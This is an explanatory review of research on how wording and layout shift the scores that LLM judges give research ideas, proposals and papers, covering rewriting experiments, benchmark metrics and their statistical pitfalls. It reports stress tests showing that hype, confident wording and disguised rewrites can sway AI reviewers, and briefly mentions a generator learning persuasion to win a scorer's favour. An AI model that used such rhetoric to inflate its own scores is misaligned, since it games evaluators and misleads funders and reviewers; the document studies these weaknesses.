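# Surface-feature biases when language models score research proposals

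## What is a surface-feature bias, and how can it be measured?

A research proposal describes a study's question, method, experiments and resources before any results exist. Funders choose among proposals when they award grants. Automated research systems must also choose, because they can generate hundreds of ideas but test only a few. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make some of these choices. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to score, compare or rank texts, here research proposals or papers. A surface-feature bias is a systematic change in the judge's score caused by a text's wording or layout rather than the research it describes.

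Using AI to assess research proposals is recent and contested. In September 2026 CRANE, a network supported by the public funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), used an AI tool to reject half the proposals in a cybersecurity call before any person had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Academics protested, and ten days later the network had promised to redo the review, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). The guidelines in the European Research Council's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) forbid reviewers from having an AI system assess a proposal's merit, even if the system runs on their own computer.

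### How an LLM judge scores a proposal

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process of judging with a language model as E ← P(x ⊕ C). x is the text under evaluation, and C is everything placed around it, including the instructions, the rubric and perhaps examples or background literature. ⊕ joins x and C into one input, P is the model, and E is the verdict, which the model generates word by word like any other output. The rubric lists the criteria and the scale. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, used five criteria for research ideas: novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity.

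In pointwise scoring, the judge gives one text a score, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise scoring, it picks the better of two texts, sometimes with a tie allowed. Gu and colleagues report that LLM judges agree with people more closely when comparing pairs than when giving scores. But comparing each of 100 proposals with every other takes 4,950 judgments, against 100 for pointwise scoring. With either method, somebody then ranks the proposals and keeps the top few, so a small error, such as half a point, can decide the outcome for a proposal just below the cutoff, though it won't matter for one at the bottom of the list.

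Proposals also give a judge less to work with than finished papers do. A paper reports results, so a reader can check whether the numbers support the claim and whether the comparison was fair. A proposal offers a plan and a forecast, and experts disagree a good deal about those. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) examined 2,267 applications to two UK research councils and found an average rank correlation of only 0.24 between individual reviewers and 0.38 between panel members (1 would mean identical rankings, 0 no relation). The best of six open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B, averaged over ten runs, reached 0.26 with the reviewers' average score and 0.19 with individual reviewers. Agreement was higher in *IdeaScientist* (2026), which covers 50 machine-generated proposals. Two experts agreed at 0.56, and the three best LLM judges correlated with the experts'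 average at 0.51 to 0.59.

Correlations like these show that a judge's scores reflect something experts also respond to, but they can't rule out that wording affects the scores. If a judge adds half a point to every proposal written in grand language, its correlation with the experts may fall only slightly, or may rise if the experts also like grand language.

### Substance, surface and the score between them

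The substance of a proposal is what would be done and why it might work: the question, the mechanism, the method, the assumptions and the planned tests. A surface feature is a property of the wording or layout that can change without changing the substance. Examples include sentence length, headings, technical vocabulary, and the balance between hedges, which weaken a claim ("may", "appears"), and boosters, which strengthen it ("clearly", "invariably").

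Ji and colleagues write an idea as I = (S, T), with S for its substance and T for its style. A rewrite p replaces T with a new style T_p and leaves S alone. The bias of that rewrite is then

Δ_p = J(S, T_p) − J(S, T),

where J is the judge's score under the same rubric and with the same background material. If the judge responds to substance alone, Δ_p averages zero over many proposals. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, state the same condition in terms of expected scores. The expectation matters, because any one score contains some chance.

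Take an invented proposal in plain wording:

*We will grow 200 tomato seedlings in one greenhouse, water half of them at dawn and half at noon with the same amount of water, and weigh the plants after six weeks. We expect the dawn group to be heavier, because less water evaporates before it reaches the roots.*

And in grand wording:

*Feeding a warming planet demands a new vision of water. In this landmark study we will grow 200 tomato seedlings in one greenhouse, water half of them at dawn and half at noon with the same amount of water, and weigh the plants after six weeks. We expect the dawn group to be heavier, because less water evaporates before it reaches the roots.*

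Suppose a judge gives the plain version 5.8 out of 10 and the grand version 6.6, so Δ_p is 0.8. (These scores, like all the tomato scores below, are also invented.) Both versions describe the same seedlings, water and weighing, and the extra words in the grand version add no information.

Research on LLM judges outside science had found several effects of this kind before anyone tested proposals. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists position bias, length bias and self-preference (a judge's tendency to favor its own text or text by similar models) as already established, and adds score shifts caused by features of the scoring prompt, such as the order of rubric items. Xu and colleagues tested seven cues on answers to benchmark questions. Three changed the answer by padding it with extra phrases, inserting academic-looking citations or changing its tone. The other four left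 the answer untouched and added a label that credited it to a stronger or weaker model, named the author's social group, claimed that the text had been carefully revised, or reported that 92% of reviewers had found it helpful. Position, meaning which of two texts comes first, is separate from wording, but it can spoil a pairwise test of wording unless the experimenter runs every pair in both orders.

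### Why a correlation proves little

The easiest test would be to check whether a judge's scores rise with some feature of style across a few hundred proposals, but the result could mislead because style may be related to the quality of the ideas. If able researchers also write better, a judge that scored only substance would still give higher scores to the better-written proposals. If people who write grandly tend to have weak ideas, a judge that strongly favors grand writing might show no correlation at all.

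Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied this problem for reward models, which score chatbot answers during training. The naive estimate is the average score of texts with a feature minus the average score of texts without it. The goal is to estimate the average treatment effect, E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))], where R is the score and Y(1) and Y(0) are the same text with and without the feature. To show how much the two can differ, they took film reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. Starting with a vowel should not affect a review's score, but the naive estimate showed a penalty for it, which grew as they added typos. On real reward models, they found that much of the well-known "length bias" may come from such naive comparisons.

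There is direct evidence that the link between style and quality in scientific writing varies. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang et al., 2025) drew on 2.1 million preprints. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among preprints with no detected LLM assistance, but a lower chance among those with detected assistance. Promotional language followed the same pattern. Publication is a rough proxy for quality, and the detector makes mistakes. But if the relation can change sign depending on who or what did the writing, a judge's scores could correlate with style in opposite directions in an old and a new batch of proposals, even if the judge hasn't changed.

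### The controls in a rewriting experiment

A rewriting experiment holds the author and the idea fixed. The experimenter makes a content-preserving rewrite of a text (a new version meant to change only its wording), has the judge score both versions, and averages the difference over many texts. The author's ability therefore can't explain the difference. However, an LLM usually does the rewriting, and LLMs make changes beyond those requested.

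Reber and colleagues give a neat case. A film review full of typos scored −7.6 with a reward model. They asked GPT-4o to change one trivial feature, and the new version scored −5.6. When they asked it to change the feature back, the score stayed at −5.6. The two points had come from the spelling, which GPT-4o had corrected without instructions. A neutral paraphrase guards against this: the same rewriter rephrases the text with no new style, and the experimenter subtracts whatever that does to the score. Say the paraphrased tomato proposal gets 6.0. Then 0.2 of the original 0.8 comes merely from a trip through the rewriter, and 0.6 remains for the grand wording. (The plain score cancels out of this sum. One may as well compare the grand version with the paraphrase directly.)

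*RATE* handles this by rewriting each text, rewriting the result again, and comparing the two rewrites, so that both contain the rewriter's unrequested changes. This works if those changes are the same in both directions and simply add to the effect of the feature. The first condition seems doubtful for proposals. An LLM asked to make a plan sound grand may invent a benefit, while one asked to make it sound plain may delete a real one. *Style over Substance* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used a different method on 504 full papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. It had the same model rewrite each paper in two opposite directions, for example with more and with less confident wording, and compared the two versions.

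All of this assumes that the rewrites preserve the original content. Automatic checks of this are a little too easy to pass. Macharla Vasu and colleagues report semantic similarities of 0.997 or more between originals and rewrites, but between 57% and 80% of the matched sentences were identical, and a changed sample size or a lost "not" would barely lower the score. A stricter automatic measure of factual consistency gave 0.895 to 0.982. People therefore have to read the pairs. Two annotators did this for 320 pairs of research ideas from Ji and colleagues and judged the substance intact in 93.1% of them, but in only 87.5% of the most heavily hyped rewrites. If one in eight of these rewrites altered the idea, some of the score shift may be deserved. Results were similar for peer reviews. In *Judging a Review by its Cover*, Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) had graduate students check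 50 rewritten reviews, and the students judged the feedback equivalent in 94% of their annotations.

An LLM judge can also score the same text differently on different runs. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had six judges review ten papers ten times each on a ten-point scale, and the scores for a single paper varied with a standard deviation between 0.48 (GPT-5.5) and 1.24 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). With a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the 0.6-point difference in the tomato example would be indistinguishable from noise if each version were scored only once. Averaging ten scores per version reduces the 0.7 to roughly 0.2. Using a large sample of proposals also reduces the noise in the average difference.

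Noise also changes decisions. When the same papers appeared in wording typical of native and of non-native writers of English, Gemini 3.5 Flash put only the native version above the acceptance line for 11.1% of papers, and only the non-native version for 10.9%. Decisions therefore differed on 22% of papers, but this total is not evidence of bias because the changes in each direction nearly cancel. Any index that averages the size of the shifts and ignores their direction has the same problem, including the one in Ji and colleagues' benchmark, SciStyleBench. An unbiased judge whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 would show an average difference of about 0.56 between two versions from noise alone, so such an index needs a noise baseline for comparison.

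The rewriter should also come from a different model family than the judge. Otherwise self-preference can be mistaken for a preference for a particular style. Neither of the two main experiments fully meets this condition. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to rewrite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as one of their judges, and Ji and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite and DeepSeek-V3.2 as one of theirs. The effect on their results is probably limited, because both experiments compare one machine rewrite with another and include judges from other families.

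If an experiment finds no effect, the feature may not influence the judge, or the rewrites may have changed the feature too little. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that native and non-native wording made little difference to the scores, so they checked whether their rewrites could detect a bias they had introduced deliberately. On 126 of the papers, they told three of the judges to "place substantial weight on the linguistic style". The native version then won 6.8 times as often as it lost with GPT-5.5, 4.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.2 times with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Without the instruction, the ratios for these three judges were between 0.9 and 1.3. The rewrites were therefore strong enough to expose a judge that gives style a lot of weight, but the test could still miss a weaker preference.

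Showing that a judge is robust requires a further test, because a failure to detect a shift may only mean that the sample was small. Amirshahi and colleagues ran both tests on 29 LLM-based measures of peer-review quality, using GPT-5-mini as the judge and 4,044 rewrites. The average shift differed from zero for 23 measures, and was demonstrably smaller than a set margin for only six. Because they set the margin at a fifth of the standard deviation of each measure's own score differences, a measure of relevance failed the second test over an average shift of 0.012 on a five-point scale, which is too small to matter. A margin in points, based on how far apart proposals score near the funding cutoff, would be more useful to a funder.

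As a control, the experiment also needs versions of the proposals in which the substance is better or worse, and the judge's scores should rise or fall accordingly. Without this control, a judge that gives every proposal a 6 would pass any test for style bias.

### When style is evidence

Whether a nonzero Δ_p counts as bias depends on the criterion being scored. Funders and conferences often ask reviewers to grade clarity, and both Macharla Vasu and colleagues and Ji and colleagues gave their judges a clarity scale. In the second experiment, clarity scores moved most when the style changed, which may be right if some versions were clearer. Feasibility scores moved next most, which is harder to defend, because mentioning a warming planet in the proposal doesn't change how much room the greenhouse has. An overall score that includes clarity can also move a little for good reasons. Amirshahi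 and colleagues dealt with this problem by leaving out every measure meant to capture style or readability.

Some apparent matters of wording also carry information. "200 seedlings" lets a reader work out whether the trial could detect a plausible difference, and "many seedlings" does not, so replacing one with the other changes S. Hedges are harder to classify, because "may" can be a verbal habit or an honest report of the author's doubt. Macharla Vasu and colleagues instructed their rewriter to change only the expressed confidence and to leave the scope and evidence of each claim alone, but their own sample passage shows how hard that is. The confident version says that papers in different styles "invariably differ" in content, while the cautious one says they "tend also to differ". A single counterexample would refute the first claim but not the second. A judge that scores the two versions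 differently is therefore responding to a real difference, although a bolder claim on the same evidence should, if anything, score lower.

The deeper disagreement is over whether it is an error for a judge to respond to pure style. If careful researchers tend to write carefully, a judge that can't fully assess a proposal's substance would do well to take the writing into account. It would still fail the rewriting test, because the style of a rewritten proposal no longer reflects how careful its author is. On this view, the test measures how much a judge relies on style, and that reliance is an error only if style is a weak sign of the author's care among the proposals the judge actually has to score.

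That seems right, but the tie is getting weaker. The reversal that Kusumegi and colleagues found is what one would expect once a single prompt can produce polish, and applicants who learn that a judge rewards grand claims will add them. The defense therefore fails for features that anyone can add to any proposal, such as a sentence about feeding the planet. It holds up much better for features that require knowledge of the work to get right, such as a sample size that fits the expected effect or a hedge on the one assumption that is doubtful.

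## What happens to an idea's score when only its wording changes?

SciStyleBench, which Ji and colleagues released in August 2026, is the most detailed rewriting experiment on research ideas so far. Six LLM judges scored 15 versions of each of 600 ideas, and their scores changed with the wording. It is harder to say how much of that change is bias, because the benchmark's main measure ignores the direction of each change and counts random scoring noise along with real preferences. One erratic judge also raises the average considerably.

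### Fifteen versions of one idea

The ideas come from papers at ICLR and NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, and cover biology, mathematics, astronomy and economics as well as computer science. They are therefore summaries of finished work, not funding proposals. Real proposals are hard to get because, as Yusuf points out, funders usually keep reviewers' scores and unsuccessful applications confidential.

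DeepSeek-V3 wrote the variants. Three of the 15 versions are reference points: the original text, a paraphrase, and a "plain core" without the rhetoric. Five change the style but are meant to keep the substance, and three change the substance. The table applies most of these to the tomato proposal, with an invented sentence and score for each.

| Version | What the rewriter does | In the tomato proposal | Score |
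|---|---|---|---|
| Plain core | Removes rhetorical packaging | "We will grow 200 tomato seedlings in one greenhouse." | 5.8 |
| Paraphrase | Rephrases and keeps the meaning | "We will raise 200 young tomato plants in a single greenhouse." | 6.0 |
| Verbose | Expands the description | "The seedlings, 200 of them in all, will grow side by side in one and the same greenhouse." | 6.3 |
| Grand narrative | Adds a broad, visionary frame | "Feeding a warming planet demands a new vision of water." | 6.6 |
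| Overconfident | States claims with more certainty | "The dawn group will certainly be heavier." | 5.7 |
| Novelty emphasis | Stresses how new the idea is | "This is the first study to take the hour of watering seriously." | 6.4 |
| Application framing | Stresses practical value | "Growers everywhere could save water by changing one habit." | 5.8 |
| Hollow | Removes the support, keeps the persuasion | "We will explore how the timing of water shapes growth." | 5.1 |
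| Flawed | Adds a logical weakness | "The dawn group will also get twice as much water." | 5.8 |
| Enriched | Adds substance | "We will weigh the soil daily to measure evaporation." | 6.2 |

The last four versions each combine more than one change. "Deceptive hollow" adds grand narrative and novelty emphasis to the hollow version. "Confident flaw" presents the flawed plan with great certainty, and "verbose enriched" presents the added substance in a wordier text. "Ultimate hype" combines grand narrative, novelty emphasis and application framing, and should leave the plan itself unchanged.

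Style and substance are sometimes hard to separate. Ji and colleagues describe the verbose version as one that expands the text "with additional detail", and a detail about the method can be substance. In their human check, the substance was intact in 93.1% of pairs of original and rewrite according to the paper's text, and 92.5% according to its table. These shares are close even though the text reports 320 pairs and the table lists 240, with 40 for each of six rewrites. The table omits novelty emphasis and application framing, which would make up the difference at 40 pairs each.

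More importantly, the annotators said the two versions seemed equal in scientific quality for 95% of the paraphrases, 87.5% of the grand narratives and 82.5% of the ultimate hype rewrites. Either some of the hyped rewrites changed the idea, or the hype swayed the annotators too.

Each judge scored the versions in three settings. In the first, it saw only the idea. In the second, it also saw papers from a fixed pool for the idea's field. In the third, it saw the idea and the 50 most relevant papers from a search based on the original idea. The judges saw only the papers' titles and abstracts, and all versions of an idea came with the same papers in the same order. Each setting had 9,000 texts to score.

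### What the three measures count

The Style Bias Index (SBI) is supposed to show how far a change of style moves the score. For a rewrite p,

SBI(p) = average of |(J_p − J_plain) − (J_para − J_plain)|,

where J_p, J_plain and J_para are the judge's scores for the rewrite, the plain core and the paraphrase of the same idea. The average runs over all ideas and over the five criteria. The plain score enters twice with opposite signs, so it cancels:

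SBI(p) = average of |J_p − J_para|.

The index is the average distance between a rewrite's score and the paraphrase's score, so the plain core's score does not affect it. For the grand tomato proposal, |0.8 − 0.2| and |6.6 − 6.0| both give 0.6. The distances for the five style-only versions in the table are 0.3, 0.6, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, which give an SBI of 0.36. Two of those versions scored below the paraphrase, so the average change is only +0.16 when the signs are kept.

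Because the SBI uses absolute differences, shifts in opposite directions add up instead of canceling. Noise adds up too, which is why the unbiased judge in the previous section had an average difference of 0.56. If that judge also favored a style by 0.3 points, its SBI would rise only to about 0.61, assuming the noise follows a bell curve.

The SBI does have one solid use, as an upper bound on the average shift in a judge's scores. The average of signed changes can't exceed the average of their sizes, so if a judge has an SBI of 0.3 for some rewrite, that rewrite raises or lowers its scores by at most 0.3 points on average.

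The Substance Recognition Rate (SRR) covers pairs (a, b) of versions in which a has the better substance: enriched against plain, plain against hollow, and plain against flawed. It is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the right order,

SRR = average of 1[J(a) > J(b)],

where 1[...] is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. In the tomato example, the enriched version beats the plain one (6.2 to 5.8) and the plain one beats the hollow one (5.8 to 5.1), but the plain and flawed versions tie at 5.8. The SRR is 2/3, because a tie counts as a failure.

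The Adversarial Win Rate (AWR) uses the same formula on harder pairs, in which a good idea in plain wording is compared with a weak idea in persuasive wording. If the deceptive hollow proposal scores 5.6 and the confident flaw scores 6.1, the plain version's 5.8 beats only the first, so the AWR is 1/2.

A low SRR or AWR is ambiguous because of the rule on ties. A judge that ties on every pair gets 0, and so does a judge that picks the worse version every time. Separate counts of wins, ties and losses would distinguish these two judges.

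### How the judges did

Four of the six judges are general-purpose models whose weights anyone can download. The table gives their results when they scored the raw text directly, as SBI / SRR / AWR. A good judge has a low first number and high second and third numbers. (The paper also tests three remedies: a prompt that warns the judge about style, notes on each text's style from a strong LLM, and similar notes from a trained module called SciStyleExtractor.)

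| Judge | No literature | Fixed papers for the field | Papers retrieved for the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.780 / 0.86 / 0.94 | 0.476 / 0.70 / 0.85 | 0.660 / 0.84 / 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.308 / 0.51 / 0.63 | 0.262 / 0.44 / 0.52 | 0.265 / 0.42 / 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.487 / 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.418 / 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.202 / 0.40 / 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.354 / 0.02 / 0.01 | 1.418 / 0.30 / 0.09 | 0.165 / 0.11 / 0.25 |
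| Average of all four | 0.732 / 0.54 / 0.58 | 0.644 / 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.323 / 0.44 / 0.53 |
| Average without Llama | 0.525 / 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.385 / 0.61 / 0.70 | 0.376 / 0.55 / 0.63 |

Over the three settings, the four judges average 0.566 / 0.504 / 0.554, the figures Ji and colleagues report in their abstract. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, strongly affects these averages. Its SBI is the highest of the four in two settings and the lowest in the third, and without literature it ordered only 2% of the substance pairs correctly, compared with about half expected by chance. Without Llama, the averages become 0.429 / 0.624 / 0.700. The other three judges still respond to wording, but they recognize better substance more often than not and usually prefer a good idea in plain wording to a bad one in polished wording.

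The paper's title, *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, is hard to reconcile with the averages in the last two columns. If persuasive wording easily beat substance, the judges should do worse when the weaker idea gets the persuasive wording. On average they did slightly better, with the AWR above the SRR whether or not Llama is included. The two rates use different pairs, so this doesn't prove that persuasive wording hurts weak ideas. Telling an enriched idea from a plain one may just be harder than spotting a hollow one.

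Some differences in the table are also within the margin of error. For the two rates, the paper prints "standard errors" equal to p(1 − p)/100, where p is the rate. This is the square of the standard error for 100 comparisons, so the correct standard error seems to be its square root, which is at most 0.05. Chance could easily explain Qwen3.5-27B's drop from 0.51 to 0.44, but not DeepSeek-V3.2's drop from 0.76 to 0.40.

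Clarity scores moved the most, by 1.185 points on average, followed by feasibility scores at 0.702. If these figures cover the same judges and settings as the overall 0.566, clarity accounts for about two-fifths of the total change, and the other four criteria, including feasibility, average 0.41. The SBI can't show why feasibility scores moved. Extra words might make a plan look better worked out, or grand framing might make it look too ambitious.

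Wording can affect clarity scores without much effect on other criteria. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared native and non-native wording in full papers, four of their six judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the native version slightly higher clarity scores. Scores for soundness, significance and evidence stayed largely the same. This is roughly how a judge should behave, though the study tested a different change of style and used full papers rather than proposals.

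### Why a low SBI can be a bad sign

A judge that gives every text a 6 is useless, yet it has a perfect SBI of 0. OpenReviewer, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to write scientific reviews, came close to this with the fixed papers for the field, scoring 0.078 on SBI and 0 on both SRR and AWR. Ji and colleagues think its scores had collapsed to nearly constant values, and warn that the three measures should only be interpreted together.

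Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, describe a judge by two probabilities: S, that its verdict stays the same after an edit that shouldn't matter, and R, that its verdict changes after an edit that should. Any combination of the two is possible. For example, a judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0. They tested seven LLM judges on deciding whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, with people determining which edits mattered. At settings where the judges had an S of at least 0.90, the average S was 0.945 but the average R was only 0.319, so the judges usually kept their verdicts even when an edit should have changed them.

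The two Qwen models show the same trade-off in milder form. The larger one looks much less biased, with less than half the smaller one's SBI in two of the three settings, but it recognizes better substance far less often, at 0.46 against 0.80 averaged over the settings. One possible reason is that the smaller model spreads its scores more widely. For example, a judge might separate good plans from flawed ones by 2 points and favor grand wording by 0.6. If all its score differences were divided by four, these would become 0.5 and 0.15. The SBI would fall by three-quarters, but the ranking and the advantage of grand wording relative to substance would stay the same. If the judge then rounded its scores to whole numbers, many of the small differences would become ties, and the SRR would fall too. Dividing the shift from style by the shift from a known change in substance would be more informative.

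### Does literature help?

For judges other than Llama, access to relevant papers seems to flatten scores more than it improves judgment. Averaged over four judges, the SBI falls from 0.732 without literature to 0.323 with retrieved papers, but most of that drop comes from Llama. Without Llama, the SBI falls from 0.525 to 0.376, while the SRR also falls, from 0.71 to 0.55, and the AWR from 0.77 to 0.63. Ji and colleagues describe "limited gains" in the SRR and AWR, but with retrieved papers both rates fell for every general judge except Llama. The pattern is clearest in DeepSeek-V3.2, where literature more than halved the response to style and nearly halved the recognition of substance.

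A mundane explanation is that the 50 abstracts take up far more room than the idea and are the same for all 15 versions, so their influence on the judge pulls the scores together. Ji and colleagues also do not describe removing the source paper from the search results. If it was among the 50, the judge may have treated every version as work that had already been done.

A judge can also ignore the literature it is given. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) examined RAG-Novelty, in which a language model rates a paper's novelty after reading about related work. On 200 ICLR papers that reviewers had rated very high or very low, its ratings correlated with the reviewers' scores for technical novelty at 0.69. When Liu and Zhai replaced the related work with that of another paper chosen at random, the correlation was 0.68, so the model had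 evidently rated the title and abstract and made little use of the rest. Its ratings also still correlated with reviewers' scores after a deep paraphrase, so the system was at least not relying on the exact words.

### What happens to the shortlist

To see whether style affects selection, Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas in each style and compared the top of each list with the top of the plain-style list. Membership changed by 4.6% for the top 5 and by 15.9%, or about five ideas, for the top 30.

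These numbers don't measure how much an applicant gains from hype. Each ranking compares ideas written in the same style, so if grand wording added exactly 0.6 points to every idea, the shortlist would not change. In a real call, plain and grand proposals compete with each other, and 0.6 points could decide many cases near the cutoff. The figures may also overstate how much style changes the shortlist, because a noisy judge that scored the same plain texts twice would also produce two different shortlists. That comparison is needed before attributing the changes to style.

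The choice of judges limits all these results. None of the six is a leading proprietary model. ChatGPT appears only in a side check, where its ranking correlated with human annotators' at 0.88, compared with 0.84 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The four general judges differ so much from one another that it would be rash to apply their average to models the benchmark didn't test.

### Does hype raise or lower the score?

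Ji and colleagues plot the average signed change for each judge but don't report the numbers, so their paper gives no usable estimate of how much grand or novelty-laden wording helps. The ceiling gives a rough bound for Qwen3.5-27B. Compared with a paraphrase, these rewrites have an average effect of at most about 0.3 points in either direction, though a single style could have a larger effect.

For newer judges, the available estimates of the direction and size of wording effects come from full papers. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, shifting one rhetorical feature at a time in either direction. Five models then reviewed the rewritten papers: GPT-5.5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.5 Flash. More assertive wording about claims and novelty raised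 the overall score by 0.19 points on average, and more cautious wording lowered it by 0.35. Framing the work's scope more broadly raised the score by 0.14, and framing it more narrowly lowered it by 0.29. The presentation of evidence produced the largest contrast, with the score rising by 0.29 when the paper's favorable comparisons were emphasized and falling by 0.30 when they were played down.

So hype tends to raise scores, at least for papers, but modesty lowers them by more. Perhaps the originals were already fairly assertive, which left little room for more hype. (Macharla Vasu and colleagues also varied confidence in full papers, but their results belong with the question of hedging.) The findings on novelty and scope may apply to proposals, since every proposal makes claims about both, but the finding on evidence can't apply directly because a proposal has no results to emphasize.

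Results also varied a good deal around these averages. The same kind of rewrite could raise or lower scores, depending on the judge. When Li and colleagues asked for all six favorable changes at once, the closest they came to ultimate hype, the versions by Claude Opus 4.8 gained substantially and those by GPT-5.5 hardly at all. The rewriters could also change captions, tables and the presentation of some numbers, so some of the gain may not come from rhetoric.

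They also found that papers with low initial scores tended to rise after a rewrite and papers with high ones tended to fall. Noise alone produces this pattern, so it doesn't show that rewriting helps weak papers most. A paper whose first score was low by chance will usually score higher the second time, whether or not its wording has changed. Comparing opposite rewrites of the same paper avoids this problem, because both start from the same original.

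### Other experiments on proposals and ideas

In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewording can hide that an idea is old. They turned the abstracts of 100 papers from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, into short research proposals at four levels of disguise. The lightest only changes "we did" to "we will". The second paraphrases everything, and the third also changes the motivation, the order and the name of the method. The heaviest starts from a different problem, drops the specific numbers and should look unrelated to a hurried reader. They then ran the proposals through the novelty checks of several automated research systems, giving each check a small pool of papers that included the original.

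One of these checks compares words and uses no language model. It caught 90 of the 100 most lightly disguised proposals and none of the more deeply disguised ones. The other checks all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and their results changed much less as the disguise got deeper. The check from the CoI-Agent system, for example, caught 100, 99, 96 and 93 proposals from the lightest disguise to the deepest.

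A steady detection rate can again mean that a judge isn't comparing proposals with the literature. One check caught every disguise at every depth, but it also rejected 359 of 380 proposals when Liu and colleagues removed the original paper from the pool, leaving nothing to catch. CoI-Agent's check also had a steady rate but rejected only 31 of the 380, which suggests that it did use the literature, perhaps because it had the narrow task of deciding whether one of the papers had already done the same work.

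The check from ResearchAgent, another automated system, was less steady than the others. Its judge rates originality from 1 to 5 and fails proposals that score below 4. It failed 77 of the lightest disguises but between 91 and 94 of the deeper ones, so rewording seems to have made the same ideas look less original. But none of the disguises was designed to sound grander than the others, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote and judged them. The experiment is better evidence of whether judges can recognize a reworded idea than of whether they reward hype.

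Training against real outcomes may also make a judge steadier. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models, including Qwen3-8B, to predict which of two ideas would do better on a language-processing benchmark. When Gemini 2.5 Pro restated the winning idea in each test pair, the trained models' accuracy hardly changed. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) added the names of famous labs, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the losing ideas. The names did not sway a version of GPT-4.1 trained on past results. Both tests used judges trained on thousands of examples in which only the outcome counted. A model that is just given a rubric and a proposal has had no such training. A neutral restatement is also a gentler test than hype.

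Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide more indirect evidence in *TIGER*. They trained a small model to write research ideas that a scoring model would rate highly. Normally the scoring model saw a neutral rewrite of each idea, so that persuasive wording would not raise the idea's score. In a second version of the training, it saw each idea as written. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, preferred the ideas from the first version in 45 of 76 pairs. The preference is in the direction expected if the second model had learned to write persuasively instead of thinking of better ideas, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than one time in ten.

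Rewording also had very little effect in two further experiments that didn't use an LLM judge. In *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026), an LLM reduced 6,000 US federal grant abstracts to their key points and wrote them out again. A computed measure of how much each abstract differs from the previous year's grants stayed almost the same. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), GPT-4 rephrased 200 people's product ideas in the style of its own ideas, and human raters said how likely they would be to buy each product. The rephrasing changed their ratings by less than one percentage point on average, and the data rule out an average gain of more than 2.3 points.

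## Does confident wording raise the score?

Every LLM judge that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested scored confidently worded papers higher than hedged ones. Most of the gap arose because the judges marked papers down for containing many hedges. They gave little or nothing extra for boosters, which are words that express certainty. All of the texts were finished machine-learning papers, so applying the result to proposals is an inference.

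### How the experiment worked

The 504 ICLR submissions included 12 accepted and 12 rejected papers from each of the conference's 21 subject areas. Claude Opus 5 wrote confident, hedged, native and non-native versions of each paper. It rewrote one section at a time without seeing the rest of the paper, which gave it less material for adding content. For the confident version, it was instructed to use fewer hedges and more boosters, but no exaggerated or promotional claims. For the hedged version, it was instructed to use more hedges and fewer boosters, but no implausible hesitation. In both versions, it had to leave statements about other people's research exactly as certain as they were.

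Each judge then reviewed one version at a time, without authors' names, figures or appendices. It returned strengths and weaknesses, four scores from 1 to 4 (soundness, significance, evidence and clarity) and an overall rating from 1 to 10. The researchers then calculated a preference ratio, which is the number of papers whose confident version got the higher rating divided by the number whose hedged version did, excluding ties. They also counted a rating above 4.5 as an acceptance.

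| Judge | Confident higher | Hedged higher | Tie | Ratio | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 2.7 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% | 7.0 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% | 1.3 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 39% | 6.0 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 55% | 3.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
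| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% | 2.9 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

If the two versions were equally likely to win, a split as uneven as Gemini's would occur about one time in a hundred, and each of the others less than one time in a thousand. Most of the shifts were small. In 85% of pairs, the two ratings differed by at most one point, and the average gap ranged from 0.14 points with GPT-5.5 to 0.78 with GLM 4.7.

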